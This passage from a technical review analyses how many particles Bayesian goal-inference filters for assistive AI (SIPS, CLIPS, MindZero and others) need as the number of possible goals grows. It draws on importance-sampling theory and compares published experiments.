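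In a simulated household, a helper using MindZero with Qwen3-4B sped up tasks by 19.1% (the time without help divided by the time with help, minus one). The speedup was 2.3% with the untrained model and 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash. MindZero's speedup fell to 10.3% when the model gave only its best guess instead of several hypotheses, and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading the probability. Twelve people then worked with the helpers on four tasks. The average speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

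Some details make the comparisons harder to interpret. In a simpler grid world, MindZero achieved speedups of 23% and 24.5% and the untrained models almost none, but only MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer object first. For the household tests, the main text describes different apartments for training and testing, but the appendix lists one apartment in both sets. Zhang and colleagues left thought-tracing and AutoToM out of the live-assistance tests because they were too slow, so those tests don't compare MindZero with an explicit filter.

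According to the appendix, the household experiments still use sequential Monte Carlo to maintain the goals from one step to the next, so they don't show that a helper can work without a filter. MindZero may be more useful there as a source of good proposals than as a replacement for the filter.

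## How many particles are needed as the goals multiply

Published goal filters use between two and 1,200 particles. The number a filter needs depends on how it selects goals and whether it must also infer the person's plan. This number is easiest to calculate for a filter that draws its goals at random from a list and never adds more.

### Drawing goals from a list

With G equally likely goals, a single draw misses a given goal with probability 1 − 1/G, and k independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/G)ᵏ. Twenty draws from 20 goals therefore miss the person's goal 36% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about three draws per goal, or 59 draws for 20 goals and 2,396 for 800.

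Covering every goal on the list takes longer, since most of the later draws repeat goals that the filter already holds. When i goals are still missing, it takes G/i draws on average to find another one. The average total is

G × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G)

which is about 72 draws for 20 goals and 5,800 for 800. With 800 goals, the last missing one alone takes an average of 800 draws.

Stratified placement assigns particles to the goals in turn, so G particles are enough to put one on each of G goals. If some goals are more probable than others, the starting weights can reflect that. The wizard-game filter of Ying and colleagues places its particles this way, with one on each pair of goal and belief.

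In the pseudocode for SIPS, by contrast, each particle draws its goal from the prior. With 200 particles and 20 goals, a given goal would start with no particles only about once in 29,000 runs. Each goal would get ten particles on average, but in about 40% of runs at least one goal would start with four or fewer. Placing exactly ten on each goal would take no extra computation.

### Sample size and the quality of the proposal

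Most proposals favour some goals over others. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved a general result about how many draws a weighted sample needs in that case. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly a proposal Q fits a target distribution P. For goals, P is the posterior and the divergence is

D = Σ P(g) × ln(P(g) / Q(g))

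D is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the goals that are likely under P become less likely under Q. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that, under certain conditions, about exp(D) draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate.

If the posterior has settled on a single goal, the sum has one term and exp(D) is 1/Q(g) for that goal. A uniform proposal over G goals then requires about G draws. A proposal that gives the true goal a probability of 0.2 requires about five, whether there are 20 other goals or 20,000. Adding goals therefore requires more particles only if it lowers the probability that the proposal gives the true goal.

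Fewer particles are needed when the evidence is less decisive. If the posterior is spread evenly over m of the G goals, a uniform proposal needs about G/m draws. For example, if the goals are 800 words and 40 of them still fit the person's actions, it needs about 20 draws.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. Five draws from a proposal that gives the true goal a probability of 0.2 miss it 33% of the time, and 14 draws are needed to bring that below 5%. G draws from a uniform proposal miss the true goal about 37% of the time. If the proposal already equals the posterior, exp(D) is 1, but one draw is too few to estimate a set of probabilities.

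The bounds in the proof are looser still. With exp(D + t) draws, the average error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ratio > D + t/2)

for quantities of ordinary size, where "ratio" is a goal's posterior probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and the goal comes from the posterior. When the posterior has settled on one goal, the second term is zero. Even then, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes 10,000 times exp(D) draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis made no attempt to find the best possible bounds, because they wanted only to show that the upper and lower limits meet at about the same place.

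Goal filters rescale their weights to add up to one, and a separate theorem in the same paper covers that case. The theorem also shows how the filter can fail with too few draws. If it makes eight draws from 800 equally likely words, and the posterior has settled on one of them, the theorem implies at least a 90% chance that the filter gives all its weight to wrong words, and the exact chance is 99%.

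### When exp(D) is far too low

The result requires the proposal to give some probability to every goal that the posterior allows, since otherwise D is infinite and no number of draws is enough. The logarithm of the ratio must also stay close to its average, D, from one posterior draw to the next. If it typically varies by s, the required number of draws lies between about exp(D − s) and exp(D + s), up to a constant factor on s. This estimate works best in large systems, where D is large and s is small by comparison. For a list of 800 goals and a uniform proposal, D is at most 6.7, so the variation can easily matter as much as D.

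Suppose a uniform proposal covers 800 words, and the posterior gives the true word a probability of one half and divides the rest evenly among the other 799. The ratio of posterior to proposal probability is about 400 for the true word and 1/2 for every other word. If D is the KL divergence of the posterior from the proposal, exp(D) is only about 14. But 14 draws miss the true word 98% of the time, and the filter then gives it a probability of zero instead of one half.

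Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition for the estimate to converge, which avoids this problem. For a draw from the posterior, the ratio divided by the number of draws, n, must almost certainly be close to zero. In the example, the ratio is 400 half the time, so n must be much larger than 400. They also note that if a set has probability q under the proposal, all n draws miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so nq must be large. Setting q = 1/G gives the earlier formula for a list of equally likely goals.

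*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives another rule, based on the chi-squared divergence. It shows that a sample is accurate when n is much larger than the average of the ratio itself, without the logarithm. That average is about 200 in the example, and it can never be lower than exp(D). In some problems the average is infinite while D is finite, and *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) treats exp(D) as the relevant number there. With a finite list of goals, the average is finite as long as the proposal can suggest all of them.

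The miss probability is probably more useful than either divergence for choosing the number of particles. If the proposal gives probability q to the least likely goal that the observer must not miss, about 3/q draws will include that goal 95% of the time.

All of these results concern independent draws from one fixed proposal. They don't cover a filter that resamples and later draws from a different proposal.

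### Guessing plans as well as goals

In the original SIPS, a particle needs the right plan as well as the right goal. The KL divergence for the pair is the divergence for the goal plus the average divergence for the plan given the goal, so the number of draws needed for the goal is multiplied by the number needed for the plan. If each step matches with probability ρ, the chance of matching t steps is ρᵗ, as with the goal move in rejuvenation. Without repairs or resampling, the filter needs about ρ⁻ᵗ particles for each goal, or G × ρ⁻ᵗ in total.

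| Steps observed | Particles per goal, ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 3 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 87 | 1 million |
| 50 | 13 | 70,000 | 10¹⁵ |

With ρ at 0.8, 20 goals require about 1,700 particles after 20 steps. The total grows linearly with the number of goals and exponentially with the length of the walk.

An example from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows how much of this growth comes from having to match one particular route. On an open floor, there are 184,756 shortest routes to a gem ten columns and ten rows away. Suppose random routes are generated by tossing a coin at each step to go up or right, until an edge leaves only one direction. This produces some routes more often than others, but the mismatch is small (exp(D) is only 1.6), so a handful of weighted routes can represent the whole set. An observer, however, has to explain the one route that the person took.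 If all the routes are equally likely, a complete simulated route has a 1 in 184,756 chance of matching it, equivalent to matching each of the 20 steps with probability 0.55.

Resampling slows the growth in the number of particles needed because it replaces failed plans with copies of successful ones before every plan has failed. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and every goal explains the walk equally well. After seven steps, about 21% of the particles still match, which is below SIPS's threshold of one quarter, so the filter resamples. By then, a goal that started with ten particles has a 9.5% chance of having none that match, and a goal that started with 20 has a 0.9% chance. Each later round carries a similar risk, so the number needed per goal grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This assumes that the true goal keeps its share of the particles, which it won't do during a misleading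 detour.

Scoring the actions directly removes the factor ρ⁻ᵗ. A Boltzmann policy for the gem on the open floor gives some probability to each of the 184,756 routes, so one particle can account for whichever route the person takes. This is the main reason later filters can handle hundreds of goals with so few particles.

The saving depends on having nothing else to guess. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a filter for an observer who can't see everything in the maze, with one particle for every combination of goal and starting state. In a deterministic maze, the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows, so the filter is exact. If actions could have chance effects that the observer doesn't see, each particle would hold only one of many possible histories, and the filter would again rely on sampling.

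### The same number of particles can cost more or less

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, enumerating G goals with a search budget B over T time steps takes computation proportional to GBT. The number of particles doesn't determine the amount of planning.

A particle needs a new search only when its partial plan runs out. If k particles have an average search budget of b and their plans last ℓ steps, each goal needs about k × b × T/ℓ state expansions over T time steps. With ten particles per goal, a budget of 38 and plans of five steps, that is about 76 expansions per time step. The computation per goal in the original SIPS is therefore close to that of one policy with a budget of 100, even with ten particles. But all ten partial plans can fail to match the agent's actions, a problem that one policy avoids because it covers every route.

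The open-ended filter draws N new goals after each action and has to score each of them on all the actions so far. At step t this takes N × B × t, and adding up the steps gives

N × B × T(T + 1)/2

Updating the goals that the filter already holds adds roughly another NBT. Without any reuse of earlier results, the filter therefore saves computation compared with enumeration only if

G > N(T + 3)/2, approximately

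With 10 particles and 12 actions, the break-even point is about 75 goals. All the word lists in Block Words are longer than that, but none of the goal lists from the 2020 benchmark are. With 50 particles, the break-even point rises to about 375 goals, which is more than some of the word lists contain.

This comparison changes if the program stores and reuses the likelihood of every word it has scored. The total is then at most BT times the number of distinct words ever proposed. That can't exceed the total for enumeration, because the filter can't propose more distinct words than the list contains. In the Block Words timings, the filter took about an eighth as long as enumeration, even with 50 particles.

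A helper also has to use the posterior. CLIPS adds up the expected cost of each possible robot action over all its weighted hypotheses, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. The wizard-game model runs a simulation for each plausible hypothesis. Dropping improbable hypotheses can therefore save time even when inference is fast.

### The systems side by side

| System | Possible goals | Particles or hypotheses | How goals enter | How plans or actions are scored |
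|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPS (2020) | 3 to 20 | 10 per goal, or 30 per goal with rejuvenation | Drawn from the prior | Distance between simulated and observed states |
| CLIPS (2024) | 4 gems, or 6 to 12 household tasks | 528 in the maze | Enumerated | Boltzmann probability of actions, language-model probability of words |
| Open-ended SIPS (2024) | 145 to 807 words | 2 to 50 | Proposed from partial words after each action | Boltzmann probability of actions |
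| SIAM (2025) | Set separately for each scene | One per combination of goal, rewards, costs and belief | Enumerated | Boltzmann probability, averaged over the agent's belief |
| Filter for moving agents (2025) | Any point in an area | 1,200 | Drawn at random | Distance between predicted and measured position |
| Thought-tracing (2025) | Open-ended | 4 | Written by a language model | Language-model rating |
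| Wizard-game filter (2026) | 1 or 3 chests | One per pair of chest and wizard | Enumerated | Boltzmann probability of actions |
| Robot arm (2026) | Open-ended | Varies with the scene | Proposed by a language model | Agreement with joystick direction |

The systems with the most possible goals don't use the most particles. Open-ended SIPS can use as few as two for 807 words because its proposal often includes the right word and its policies don't have to match a route by chance. The filter for moving agents has neither advantage when it starts. Dividing the ranges for destination, target radius and arrival time into ten parts each gives 1,000 combinations, and there are more if the destination is on a plane, since it then has two coordinates. If the 1,000 combinations are equally likely, 1,200 draws miss any given one 30% of the time.

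Thought-tracing and the robot arm use language models that can generate goals nobody listed. We can't calculate how many proposals they need, because we don't know the probability that a model will generate the right goal.

### Letting the number change

A filter could start with few particles and add more when it needs them, but its weights are a poor guide to when that is. In the example with 800 words where the true word should have half the probability, a filter with 200 draws misses that word 78% of the time. When it does, all 200 weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 200, its highest possible value.

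Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a related result about the usual check, which estimates the variance of the answer from the draws. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the check will very probably pass, however hard the problem is. Their bound on this size is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the check fails in practice. They also give an example where the check gives misleading results for all sample sizes up to a million.

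Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many independent samples, and accepting the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the 800-word example with 200 draws, the average is about 17%, so this test would correctly reject the sample size. But an online observer would have to run the filter many times to compute the average. The test can also fail on longer lists. With a million words and the same 200 draws, the average would be about 0.5%, so the test would accept the sample size even though the draws would almost never include the true word. Chatterjee and Diaconis use this kind of distribution as a counterexample.

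The 95% coverage rule of Fu and colleagues adapts the number of particles to the scene, but it keeps only goals that the language model proposes at least twice. If it stops after 20 proposals, a goal that the model proposes 20% of the time has about a 93% chance of being kept, while a goal proposed 5% of the time has only a 26% chance. A rare goal's chance of getting a particle can therefore be far below 95%.

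The wizard-game model's cutoff of 0.1 for improbable hypotheses is reasonable for three chests but wouldn't work for many more. With 11 equally likely chests, each would have a probability of about 0.09, so the model would ignore all of them. A threshold relative to the most probable goal would avoid this.

### Which growth rates anyone has measured

In the 2020 experiments, SIPS visited an average of 2,099 states across all its trajectories in the gem maze, which has three goals, and 13,321 in Intrusion Detection, which has 20. That is 6.3 times as many states for 6.7 times as many goals, although Intrusion Detection has about 10²⁵ times as many possible states. In all four domains, the average was between 48 and 70 states per particle.

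These figures show that the search grew roughly in line with the number of particles. They don't show how many particles each problem needed, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used ten per goal in all these tests. The failures in Intrusion Detection suggest ten was too few there, at least without rejuvenation.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* varied the number of particles with four proposals. The table shows the average probability that the filter assigned to the true word.

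| Proposal | Proposal alone | Filter, 2 particles | 5 particles | 50 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word-like tower | 0.07 | 0.115 | 0.162 | 0.160 |
| Blocks that the person has just uncovered | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0.157 | 0.165 |
| Latest tower | 0.14 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.176 |
| Latest tower, then uncovered blocks | 0.14 | 0.153 | 0.163 | 0.176 |

With the two weaker proposals, accuracy rises by more than a third between two particles and five, then changes little. With the two better ones, two particles already do nearly as well as 50. This is roughly what the miss probability predicts. Two particles make 20 draws in ten actions. Those draws miss a word with proposal probability 0.14 about 5% of the time, and a word with probability 0.07 about 23% of the time. Five particles make 50 draws, which reduces the 23% to under 3%. The calculation assumes that every word has the average proposal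 probability, but the proposal hardly ever suggested "chump" until the end.

In the same experiments, running time rose more slowly than the number of particles with both planners. With the slower planner, 25 times as many particles took 15 times as long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no figures to support their estimate that running time grows almost in proportion to the number of actions.

The other growth rates are calculations. The values of ρ above are only illustrations, because none of these experiments measured how often a simulated plan matches a person's next step. They also didn't hold accuracy fixed and record how many particles the filter needed as the list of goals grew. The Block Words scenes could provide a first test, since their lists range from 145 to 807 words, but the published tables average over all 16 scenes.
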